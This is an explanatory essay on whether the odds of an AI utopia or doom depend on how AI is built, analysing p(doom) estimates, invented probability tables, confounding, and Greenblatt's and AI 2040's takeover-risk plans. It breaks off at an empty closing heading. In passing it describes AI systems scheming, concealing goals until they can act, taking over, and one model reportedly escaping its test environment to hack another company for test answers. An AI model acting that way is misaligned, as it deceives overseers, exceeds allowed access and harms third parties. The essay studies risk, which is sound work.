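# Does the chance of an AI utopia depend on how AI is built, and do utopia and doom come from the same variance?

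## What do the two claims say?

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI often make two claims together. The first is that the chance of utopia depends on how people develop AI, so different training techniques, a slower pace or different people in charge would change the odds. The second is that utopia and doom have the same causes, so anything powerful enough to bring about one could also bring about the other. These claims lead to different decisions. Someone who believes only the first will look for the best method and then go ahead, while someone who believes only the second has to accept both the chance of utopia and the risk of doom, or forgo both.

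The popular version of the two claims predates today's chatbots. In 2015, Urban's *The AI Revolution* told blog readers to expect either a dream or a nightmare. In October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking, opening a research centre in Cambridge, said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity" (transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*). That line is only about outcomes, but he also warned that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation unless people learn to avoid the risks, which makes sense only if what people do changes the odds. The speech therefore contains a rough form of both claims. It also contains a third idea that neither claim needs, the all-or-nothing view that there is little or nothing between the extremes.

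No standard text seems to set out both claims. They have to be pieced together from speeches, blog posts, surveys and papers, most of them written for other purposes. One example is the blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, in which the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketch five futures. In "AI-Fizzle", the technology stalls and has limited effects, good or bad. In "Singularia", AIs far beyond human ability treat people as benevolent gods would, and in "Paperclipalypse", AIs of the same power wipe people out. The best and worst of these worlds share an assumption about how powerful AI becomes, which illustrates the common-causes idea. Aaronson and Barak allow that Singularia's AIs could turn out kind through careful design or through luck, so they leave open how much the way AI is built matters, and they assign no probabilities.

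### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or humanity intend. Developers and humanity can intend different things. For example, an AI that faithfully serves the dictator who developed it is well aligned with its developer but badly aligned with everyone else.

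Utopia means a lasting future in which life is far better than today for nearly everyone. A near-best future meets a stricter standard, because it achieves most of the value that was achievable. A world without poverty or disease could be a utopia and still fall far short of that standard, which is why some philosophers think few possible futures are near-best.

Doom means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future in which nearly all value is also lost. Loss of control alone is not doom. A future in which AIs ran everything and people lived long, happy lives would not be doom, though it would be strange and many would object to it.

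Everything between utopia and doom is a middle outcome, including a future much like the present, and some people expect such an outcome. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* draws the simplified story told in AI safety circles as a curve with two peaks, one near zero value and one near full value. It argues that the future will probably remain a compromise between many parties, so its own curve has a broad middle.

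Method covers how people develop AI: the training techniques, how much autonomy they give the systems, the pace, the precautions and who is in charge. Whether to build superintelligence at all is a separate decision. The two are easy to confuse because building it very slowly is close to not building it.

### Probability and spread

In this debate, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone expects an outcome given what they know. It can't be an observed frequency, because nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence and count the good outcomes. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, argue that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so any probability of AI doom is speculation.

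The objection has some force. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that its 272 experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misaligned AI than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases can guide estimates. Still, people who decide whether to build a technology act on some degree of belief, even if they never write it down. Writing it down lets others check it for consistency. For instance, the probabilities of utopia, doom and a middle outcome have to add up to 1, and a narrow event cannot be more likely than a broader event that contains it.

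A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written P(A | B). For example, the chance that a commuter gets home late given a rail strike differs from the overall chance that the commuter gets home late.

An investment example can explain the remaining terms. Suppose someone has $1,000 to invest for a year and can choose between two funds, each with two equally likely results. A steady fund will end the year at $1,040 or $1,060, and a wild fund will end it at $600 or $1,500. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and it is $1,050 for both funds. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The steady fund's results are each $10 from the mean, so its variance is 100. The wild fund's results are each $450 from the mean, so its variance is 202,500. The tails are the extreme high and low ends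 of a distribution, and only the wild fund has substantial ones.

An investor who needs $1,400 has a one-in-two chance of getting it with the wild fund and no chance with the steady one. But the wild fund also carries an equal chance of losing $400. A well-run fund that ends at $950 or $1,500 would offer the same chance of reaching $1,400 with a much smaller possible loss. Whether the market contains such a fund is a question of fact, and we can't settle it with the arithmetic of variance. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether anything like the well-run fund exists.

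### The claims stated exactly

The method claim is that developers could choose between at least two methods, m and n, for which

P(utopia | m) ≠ P(utopia | n)

and that the difference comes from the method itself. The second condition is there because conditional probabilities can differ for other reasons. If developers were cautious mainly in worlds where alignment was easy anyway, utopia would go together with caution and caution would deserve none of the credit. Read literally, the claim is also very weak, since a difference of one in a million would satisfy it. It bears on decisions only if the gap is large enough to justify whatever the better method costs in money or delay.

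The shared-variance claim is that utopia and doom are opposite tails produced by the same causes. Take some cause, such as how capable AI becomes. As it grows, P(utopia) and P(doom) both go up. Because

P(utopia) + P(middle outcome) + P(doom) = 1

both can go up only if middle outcomes become less likely. This has an odd consequence for Hawking's line. If superintelligence really left nothing between the best and the worst, then once it existed every percentage point added to utopia would have to come off doom, and the two could no longer rise together. They could do so only at the earlier step, when people decide whether to build it.

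The claim is that both tails get fatter. "Variance" is a slightly loose word for this, because high variance does not guarantee two fatter tails. A lottery ticket, for example, has a large variance for its price, but the buyer can never lose more than the price.

Someone can also think that both extremes are possible without believing that they have common causes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. They asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, roughly meaning machines that outdo people at every task, and to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. These answers are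 as consistent with not knowing which way things will go as with believing that the extremes have common causes.

Each claim can be true without the other. The percentages in the table are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| World | Choice | Utopia | Middle outcome | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the method claim holds | No superintelligence | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| | Superintelligence, careless method | 20 | 65 | 15 |
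| | Superintelligence, careful method | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Only the shared-variance claim holds | No superintelligence | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| | Superintelligence, any method | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Both hold | No superintelligence | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| | Superintelligence, careless method | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| | Superintelligence, careful method | 50 | 40 | 10 |

In the world where only the method claim holds, humanity already faces serious dangers, such as engineered diseases, and even a carelessly built superintelligence gives some protection against them. Building it carefully improves the odds further. Whatever makes utopia more likely also makes doom less likely, so utopia and doom have no common cause.

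If only the shared-variance claim is true, the outcome depends on some fact about minds that no developer can influence, perhaps whether very high intelligence tends to come with kindness. Building superintelligence then raises the chances of utopia and doom from 1% to 30% each, no matter who builds it or how.

When both claims hold, building AI raises the chances of both utopia and doom, and the choice of method then shifts probability between them. Switching from the careless method to the careful one raises the chance of utopia by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of doom by 40. People who have this case in mind can easily misunderstand each other if one is thinking about whether to build AI and the other about how to build it.

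### What people mean by "p(doom)"

Most numbers in the public debate concern only the bad tail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as the subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. Experts' estimates cover nearly the whole range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Some of this spread comes from real disagreement about AI. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. But two people can also give different numbers because they are answering different questions.

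People who talk about "doom" may mean different events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the word usually includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. A collapse that people recovered from within a few centuries would count as doom for some speakers but not others.

The time span varies too. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. That is much more alarming than a 10% chance of any kind of doom over all time, because it covers only one event and only ten years. The time limit seems to matter less when it is long. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% both with no time limit and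 with a limit of 100 years.

People also often leave the conditions behind their number unstated. They may be assuming that superintelligence arrives, or they may be including the chance that it never does. They may be assuming that nobody makes a special effort to prevent disaster, or they may be allowing for the efforts they expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a hint of how much this could matter. Before an event at Harvard University, the researchers asked the audience an adapted version of the 5% question, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets, and got a median answer of around 50%. They list the added word among the possible reasons for the gap. The audience had also chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the word.

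Small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely it was that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and another how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause it. The question about control describes a narrower event, so its answers should be no higher, but its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. The 2022 survey had found the same two medians. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but these results make it hard to conclude much from the difference between 5% and 10%.

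*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is more careful and breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of the four, so they used rough guesses chosen to match the headline figures.

### Why "p(utopia)" is rarer and vaguer

People don't commonly quote a p(utopia) the way they quote a p(doom). Pessimism among experts does not explain this. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher put the probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome at 20% and of an extremely bad one at 5%. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

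Researchers have paid more attention to bad outcomes than to good ones, which is understandable because estimating a risk is more urgent than estimating a benefit. The abstract of *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, but it gives no figure for good outcomes. Grace and colleagues followed their general question about outcomes with three differently worded questions about extinction, to find out what respondents had meant by "extremely bad".

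Extinction is also much easier to define than utopia. People may argue about which other disasters count as doom, but they agree on what it would mean for everyone to be dead. Aaronson and Barak remark that the same future could be "Futurama", their world of broad benefits from AI, to some people and "AI-Dystopia" to others, much as people now disagree over whether modern technology has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or mainly entrenched inequality. People disagree even more about more distant futures. Some utilitarians would consider a universe full of happy simulated minds close to the best possible result, while many other people would find it horrifying.

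The threshold for utopia is just as unsettled. Two people may both put the chance of utopia at 20%, but if one means an end to poverty and disease and the other means a near-best future, the second is far more optimistic.

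## Why might one number for the chance of utopia or doom mislead?

In 2023 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio put the chance that AI turns out catastrophic at 20%. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both figures as signs of how seriously experts take the danger. As quoted, neither figure comes with a statement about how people will build the AI. This is odd in Amodei's case, because his company helps decide that.

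The argument against relying on a single number has four steps:

1. How a future with superintelligence turns out depends on what the AI systems want and on who directs them.
2. Development methods affect both.
3. So the chances of utopia and doom differ between methods.
4. Nobody knows which method people will use, so a single number is an average over methods.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a reason to accept the part about AI systems' goals. It describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Extremely powerful AI might never be built, because the science is too hard or because governments ban the research. If it is built, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to.

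The outcome also depends on who directs the AI, since even a well-aligned system could serve a dictator. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, more than AI escaping control. Nielsen's earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), points out that even if one company built perfectly safe systems, other groups with very different notions of "safe" would reuse its ideas.

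How AI is built fairly clearly affects the chances of both utopia and doom. Training shapes what a system tries to do, and the method includes choosing who is in charge. The direction of the effect is less clear. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A precaution can therefore work as intended and still make doom more likely. But the argument requires only that methods affect the chances, not that careful-sounding methods always improve them.

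The last step is a standard rule of probability:

P(U) = Σ P(m) × P(U | m)

Here U is utopia and m runs over the options, including "build no superintelligence". P(m) is the chance that people take option m, and Σ means adding up the results for all the options. The same formula works for doom. The options must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the rule to a different split, between existential outcomes that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. It allows dropping the second group only under the explicit assumption that its probability is zero.

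### An example with invented numbers

The percentages in this table are pure invention.

| Option | Utopia | Middle outcome | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 1 | 94 | 5 |
| Hurried building | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Careful building | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Suppose a forecaster is sure that people will build superintelligence, and gives a weight of 0.7 to hurried building and 0.3 to careful building. Then

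P(utopia) = 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

P(doom) = 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15% = 32.5%

Swapping the weights raises the chance of utopia to 54% and lowers the chance of doom to 22.5%. The forecaster has changed only the guess about how people will behave and has learned nothing new about AI.

In the table, the chance of doom is 40% if a government builds AI hurriedly, 15% if it builds carefully, and 5% if it doesn't build. No option has a 32.5% chance, and a government that compared 32.5% with 5% would think that building adds 27.5 percentage points to the chance of doom, when careful building adds 10 and hurried building adds 35.

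People can also reach the same p(doom) for different reasons. Suppose someone accepts every row of the table but sees a 50% chance that nobody builds superintelligence and a 50% chance that somebody builds it in a hurry. Their p(doom) is 22.5%, the same as that of the forecaster who put 0.7 on careful building, but their chance of utopia is 20.5% rather than 54%. Someone else might put doom at 32.5% however superintelligence is built, which is also the first forecaster's figure. The first forecaster thinks that switching from hurried to careful building would cut the risk by 25 points, while this person thinks it would make no difference.

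Real estimates mix facts and choices in a similar way. Cappelen and colleagues calculate p(doom) by multiplying the chances that each of their four routes to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each route a 90% chance of success gets a p(doom) of 0.01%, while someone who gives each route 10% gets about 66%. One of their intermediate characters gives a scientific barrier a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. That makes p(doom)

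0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The 20% chance of a ban is a forecast of what governments will do. If a ban were ruled out, the same character's p(doom) would be 27%, and if a lasting ban were certain, it would be zero. The overall figure of 21.6% is therefore little help to a government deciding whether to support a ban. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues grant that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more relevant for choosing between strategies.

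The average is still the right number for some purposes. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can't choose how companies build AI and can only predict what others will do. Even a committed campaigner may shift the weights only slightly. A head of government or the chief executive of a leading AI company is in a different position, because P(m) is partly a forecast of their own conduct. Nielsen calls the concept of a probability of doom "badly misleading" and reports frustration at hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own choices didn't affect it. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly complains that people treat the number like a constant of physics, when human behaviour could raise or lower it dramatically.

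### "Action-conditional doom"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for decades, is sometimes credited with popularising p(doom), but he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread of his complaints. The first is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of doom if people take a particular action. He adds that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, as in the example above. He also objects to the habit of trading such numbers, saying that most people have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities and that the number works socially as a kind of astrological sign.

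Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters found this no clearer. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a national regulation and a change of heart at the top twenty laboratories are very different. Another pointed out that any policy leaves some chance of extinction, so it matters whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%. A third commenter thought this objection was pedantic, since someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge and doesn't need the probability that a new hinge will work.

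The door comparison is fair as a point about conversation, because naming a policy reveals how someone thinks the danger arises. But people can tell when a door is fixed, whereas calling an AI policy sufficient requires judging how likely extinction would be under that policy, which is an action-conditional probability. Yudkowsky's question therefore depends on the kind of number he wanted in the first place.

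The most useful reply in the thread comes from a commenter who thinks it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate, but finds conditional probabilities more valuable in practice. The commenter prefers to estimate the chance of a bad outcome given both "some setting of the latent facts about misalignment" and some strategy for reducing the risk, or P(doom | facts, strategy). The facts might include whether AI systems scheme, which means secretly working against their developers. The strategy might be that a responsible company uses a three-year lead over its rivals to work on safety. This improves on Yudkowsky's version by separating the facts, which nobody can choose, from the strategy. If a strategy helps only when AI systems scheme, for example, its value depends on how likely scheming is. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has published risk estimates for several such plans.

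The headline number still has some use. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats it as a quick way to find out what to talk about. An employee of an AI company who puts the chance of doom at less than 1% probably needs to hear the basic arguments, while one who puts it at 80% already accepts the danger and may disagree only about what to do.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that no observation could show a p(doom) estimate to be mistaken. Conditioning on a method doesn't answer this criticism, because a conditional estimate is no easier to check, and an estimate for a method that nobody ends up using can never be checked. The essay prefers claims that could be proved wrong, such as a prediction that a certain training regime will produce deceptive behaviour. These claims are often about methods, so they bear more directly on P(doom | m) than on an average over everything people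 might do. How much they should change that estimate is a matter of judgement since, as the essay says, no model connects laboratory findings to extinction.

### What if alignment is very easy or very hard?

Even if the way AI is built affects outcomes, the difference may not be worth caring about. Careful development would matter little if alignment were easy enough for hurried developers to manage, or impossible even for careful ones. One commenter in the Yudkowsky thread assumes that sufficiently robust alignment of superintelligence is impossible in principle, and concludes that "either someone builds it or nobody builds it". On this view, the only choice that matters is whether to build it.

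The objection holds for anyone confident that alignment is extremely easy or extremely hard. Most people are unsure how hard it is, and for them the methods still give different odds. Here is one way the doom figures of 40% and 15% could arise, again with invented percentages.

| How hard alignment is | Probability | Doom if hurried | Doom if careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard but possible | 40 | 70 | 7.5 |
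| Practically impossible | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | | 40 | 15 |

In this table, how AI is built makes no difference in six cases out of ten, but building it carefully still cuts the overall risk of doom by 25 percentage points. The whole reduction comes from the row where alignment is hard but possible. If that row had a probability of 4% instead of 40%, the reduction would shrink to 2.5 points, and the harm from delay might well outweigh it. So the strength of the claim that building method matters depends heavily on how much probability someone gives to the in-between cases.

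Some aspects of how AI is built would also still matter if alignment were easy. If anyone can make an AI do exactly what they want, the outcome depends heavily on who has one. The 5% in both columns of the top row is based on the assumption that hurried and careful projects put equally decent people in charge, which may well be false.

Competition is a separate problem for the argument. Even if methods of building AI differ greatly in their effects, competition could take away the freedom to choose between them. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models conditions under which fear of a rival pushes two states into a potentially ruinous race.

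### What if future techniques are different?

One proposal, from the post about Yudkowsky's thread, is to split p(doom) into two numbers. The first is the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and is meant to capture how hard the problem is. The second is the chance of doom all things considered, which also depends on how competently humanity will deal with the problem.

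A commenter replied that people will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist at the time, not with present ones, so the first number could greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to keep quoting that number as a prediction of what will happen.

The first part of this reply is probably right, given how quickly AI methods change, although new techniques could also be more dangerous than today's. It shows that P(doom | m) is itself an average, because "careful building" covers many possible techniques, some not yet invented, and a forecaster has to weight those too. Splitting the number further doesn't solve this, because any description of a method leaves something out.

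To estimate the chance of doom, a decision-maker only needs to specify what they can settle now and average over the rest. For example, a government can require outside testing before each large increase in capability without knowing what the tests will look like in five years. The useful estimate is then the chance of doom given that rule, averaged over the techniques that might follow. An estimate that assumes present techniques is useful for the narrower question of whether to go ahead today.

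### Conditioning and causing

The remaining objection is the most serious one for a naive use of the formula. The method claim requires that the methods themselves cause the difference between them, but the circumstances in which people use them might cause it. For example, a company with a long lead over its rivals has time to be careful, and a world with such a company may also have less risk of a war over AI.

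The blogger Dynomight explains the general problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Futarchy is a proposal to make decisions using betting markets that estimate what will follow from each choice. Dynomight objects that such markets estimate only the conditional probability P(A | B). Someone deciding whether to do B needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if they make B happen, which can be very different from P(A | B).

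The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that ran in the 1960s and 1970s, is a good example. It enrolled 8,341 men who had had a heart attack and gave 2,787 of them a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. A 1980 analysis found that the five-year survival rate was about 11 percentage points higher among men who took their placebo faithfully than among those who didn't.

This was a real conditional probability, and a life insurer could have used it. But it would have been an absurd guide to action, because a pill with nothing in it is very unlikely to prevent that many deaths. The men who kept taking their pills must have differed from the others in ways that also affected survival. Some of the others may have stopped because they were getting sicker. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can affect a surprisingly wide range of outcomes. *Why is greater medication adherence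 associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their medication faithfully even had better outcomes for road and workplace accidents.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, tried to remove the confounding by adjusting for 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, such as smoking and blood pressure, and for changes in the men's health at later visits. In their main analysis, the gap in mortality fell to 0.01 percentage points. The margin of error was wide, about 12 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the result is consistent with the placebo doing nothing but doesn't prove it.

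The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that alignment is easy in half of all possible worlds and hard in the other half, and that the chance of doom is 10% in the easy worlds and 50% in the hard ones, whatever method people use. Suppose also that developers are careful in 80% of the easy worlds and 20% of the hard ones. Then

P(doom | careful) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

P(doom | hurried) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

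Careful building looks better by 24 points, but making every developer careful would leave the risk at 30%, exactly where it was.

Confounding can also make a good method look bad. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reviewed 23 studies of flu vaccines and judged 19 of them to be at high risk of bias. In some, the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with, which makes the vaccine look better than it is, while in others they already had more illnesses, which makes it look worse. If developers become careful mainly after alarming test results, careful projects will be found mostly in worlds where AI is dangerous, and the estimates will understate how much care helps.

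The averaging formula holds for ordinary conditional probabilities, whether or not the method affects the outcome. But the example also changes the weights to estimate what a push for careful building would achieve, which moves the chance of doom from 32.5% to 22.5%. That step is valid only if the percentages in the table are the chances that would result from choosing each option, so the example has to be read that way.

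The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, thinks the problem is manageable. *Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the people deciding use information that the forecast lacks. That is a real worry with AI, since companies know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders don't. One of Hanson's remedies is to make some decisions at random, so that they don't depend on the circumstances. Nobody can assign methods of building superintelligence at random and compare the results, but a forecaster can estimate how likely doom would be if a company drew its method by lot. Researchers can also run smaller experiments by training copies of the same model in different ways. That deals with the confounding, but they still have to judge whether the result would hold for far more capable systems.

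## How much do risks differ between methods?

Forecasters who have estimated the risk of several methods separately think the differences are large. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize control from people. The estimate is 7% if governments cooperate closely to slow AI down, and 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent a takeover.

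Greenblatt's plans differ in how much political will they need and how much time this gives for safety work. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the plans, put the figures in a table, along with a probability for each scenario. All the numbers are percentages.

| Plan | What it assumes | Chance of scenario | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years | 5 | 7 |
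| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10 | 13 |
| C | The leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25 | 20 |
| D | A small team inside the company works with limited computing power and little support | 45 | 45 |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15 | 75 |

*The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan C, the company aims for a quick "handoff", in which AIs take over developing and supervising their successors.

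Nobody could have measured these risks, so the estimates are Greenblatt's judgement, and *The current bottleneck is political will* calls them tentative. The plans describe circumstances as well as methods, so the difference in risk between two plans may not equal the effect of switching from one to the other.

Weighted by the chance of each scenario, the takeover risks average about 38%, and Plan D contributes 20 of those points. Moving from Plan E to Plan D cuts the risk by 30 points, and moving from D to C cuts it by another 25, but moving from C to B cuts it by only 7 and from B to A by only 6. If these figures are right, the first serious efforts bring most of the benefit, and a company that spends a few months on safety reduces the risk more than governments would by extending those months to ten years. This helps explain why Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, although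 Plan A is the safest.

Takeover also differs somewhat from doom, and it isn't the only danger. Charbel Raphael puts the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AIs, after countermeasures, at about 10%. On these estimates, a plan that halved the risk of takeover could leave most of the danger in place.

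### The AI 2040 plans

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published this scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. The two countries declare where their AI chips are, pause the training of new models, and then resume under rules that make almost all AI research public. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as top human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

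Eli Lifland, another author, has compared this Plan A with the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates, which assume that people attempt each plan from early 2029. The second column gives the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The takeover figures below are 100% minus his estimated chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover.

| Plan | Years | Misaligned takeover | Great future |
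|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | about 6 | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's programme and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% |
| C+: buy time with domestic regulation | about 1.5 | 55% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead | about 1.1 | 60% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 | 75% | 10% |

The letters don't mean exactly the same thing in the two sets of plans. Greenblatt's Plan B, for instance, is about the time the US government secures, while *AI 2040* defines Plan B by sabotage. But these differences don't seem to fully explain why Lifland's 28% for Plan A is four times Greenblatt's 7%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

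Greenblatt and Lifland agree much more about how much the choice of plan matters. Going from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk of takeover by 38 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimates and by 47 in Lifland's. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. But the two work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

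The important disagreement is about which steps reduce risk the most. In Lifland's estimates, a company that spends part of its lead on safety reduces the risk by only 15 points compared with a race, and the largest reduction, 22 points, comes last, in moving from Plan B to Plan A. In Greenblatt's, the largest reductions come from the first steps away from a race. Greenblatt's estimates therefore imply that one responsible company could do a great deal without a treaty, while Lifland's imply that most of the available risk reduction depends on an agreement between rival governments. The five authors who gave odds put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3–15%.

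A later document suggests that Greenblatt's 20% risk for Plan C is too low. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and credits the ideas to "Ryan and Thomas", evidently Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author. The company would improve its AIs until they were capable enough to take over alignment research. It would then pause, spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and hand the research over to them. The *Distillation* calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% risk. Greenblatt may have become more pessimistic, or the sentence may reflect Larsen's view. The roadmap also describes itself as a rough draft.

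Kokotajlo gives two reasons for thinking that a few months would not be enough. First, some failures stay hidden. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could conceal its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on fixing faults as they appeared. Second, a trustworthy design may need far more computing power than an untrustworthy one. If it needed ten times as much, a company in a close race could hardly provide it, but could manage with a year or two to build more data centres.

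The AI Futures Project has also explored the plans in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten of these began with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo reports that they went much better on average. This is weak support for the forecasts, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. In one, governments restricted computing power without making research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress. After a couple of years, a new administration resumed AI development at full speed, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the players solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

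*AI 2040* also doesn't treat slower development as always safer. Lifland's comparison leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, *AI 2040* recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks an agreement would last and that training more capable AIs early on would do little for safety. It prefers Plan A mainly on the grounds that a halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

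### Leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence

All these plans except the halt lead eventually to superintelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, recommends changing what people build. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). A system can have high levels of one or two of these and still be what he calls Tool AI. For example, it might be excellent at designing proteins but unable to do anything else, or answer questions on every subject but act only under close supervision.

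Aguirre argues that the three properties together make people replaceable. A system with all three can do almost any task better than a person, and without a person's help. Companies would then have reasons to hand more and more decisions to systems that people can't understand or predict. If a system lacks one of the properties, people still have to supply the breadth, the judgement or the decision to act. He expects such tools to cause serious disruption, but thinks governments can manage it as they manage other powerful technologies.

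He proposes legal caps on the computing power companies may use to train and run AI, to stop them from combining the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability.

An incident that Kokotajlo discusses shows why the combination of skill and autonomy is a worry. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for the answers to its test. This required considerable hacking skill and the freedom to take many steps without asking anyone. If an equally skilled model could only suggest commands for a person to approve, that person could have refused.

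However, an AI built as a tool may not remain one, because somebody can connect a general, intelligent system to other software and let it act by itself. A company that does this saves the wages of the people who would have supervised it. This is presumably why Aguirre relies on caps and liability instead of trusting developers to leave autonomy out. His proposal also partly addresses whether superintelligence should exist at all, since he wants nobody to build the most capable general systems until people know how to do so safely.

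Aguirre thinks that tools could provide most of the benefits people want, including medical advances and faster science. If so, his proposal would resemble the well-run investment fund, which keeps the chance of a large gain while reducing the possible loss. But he gives no probabilities for either outcome, and it is hard to know how much a civilisation restricted to tools would miss out on.

### Experiments on training

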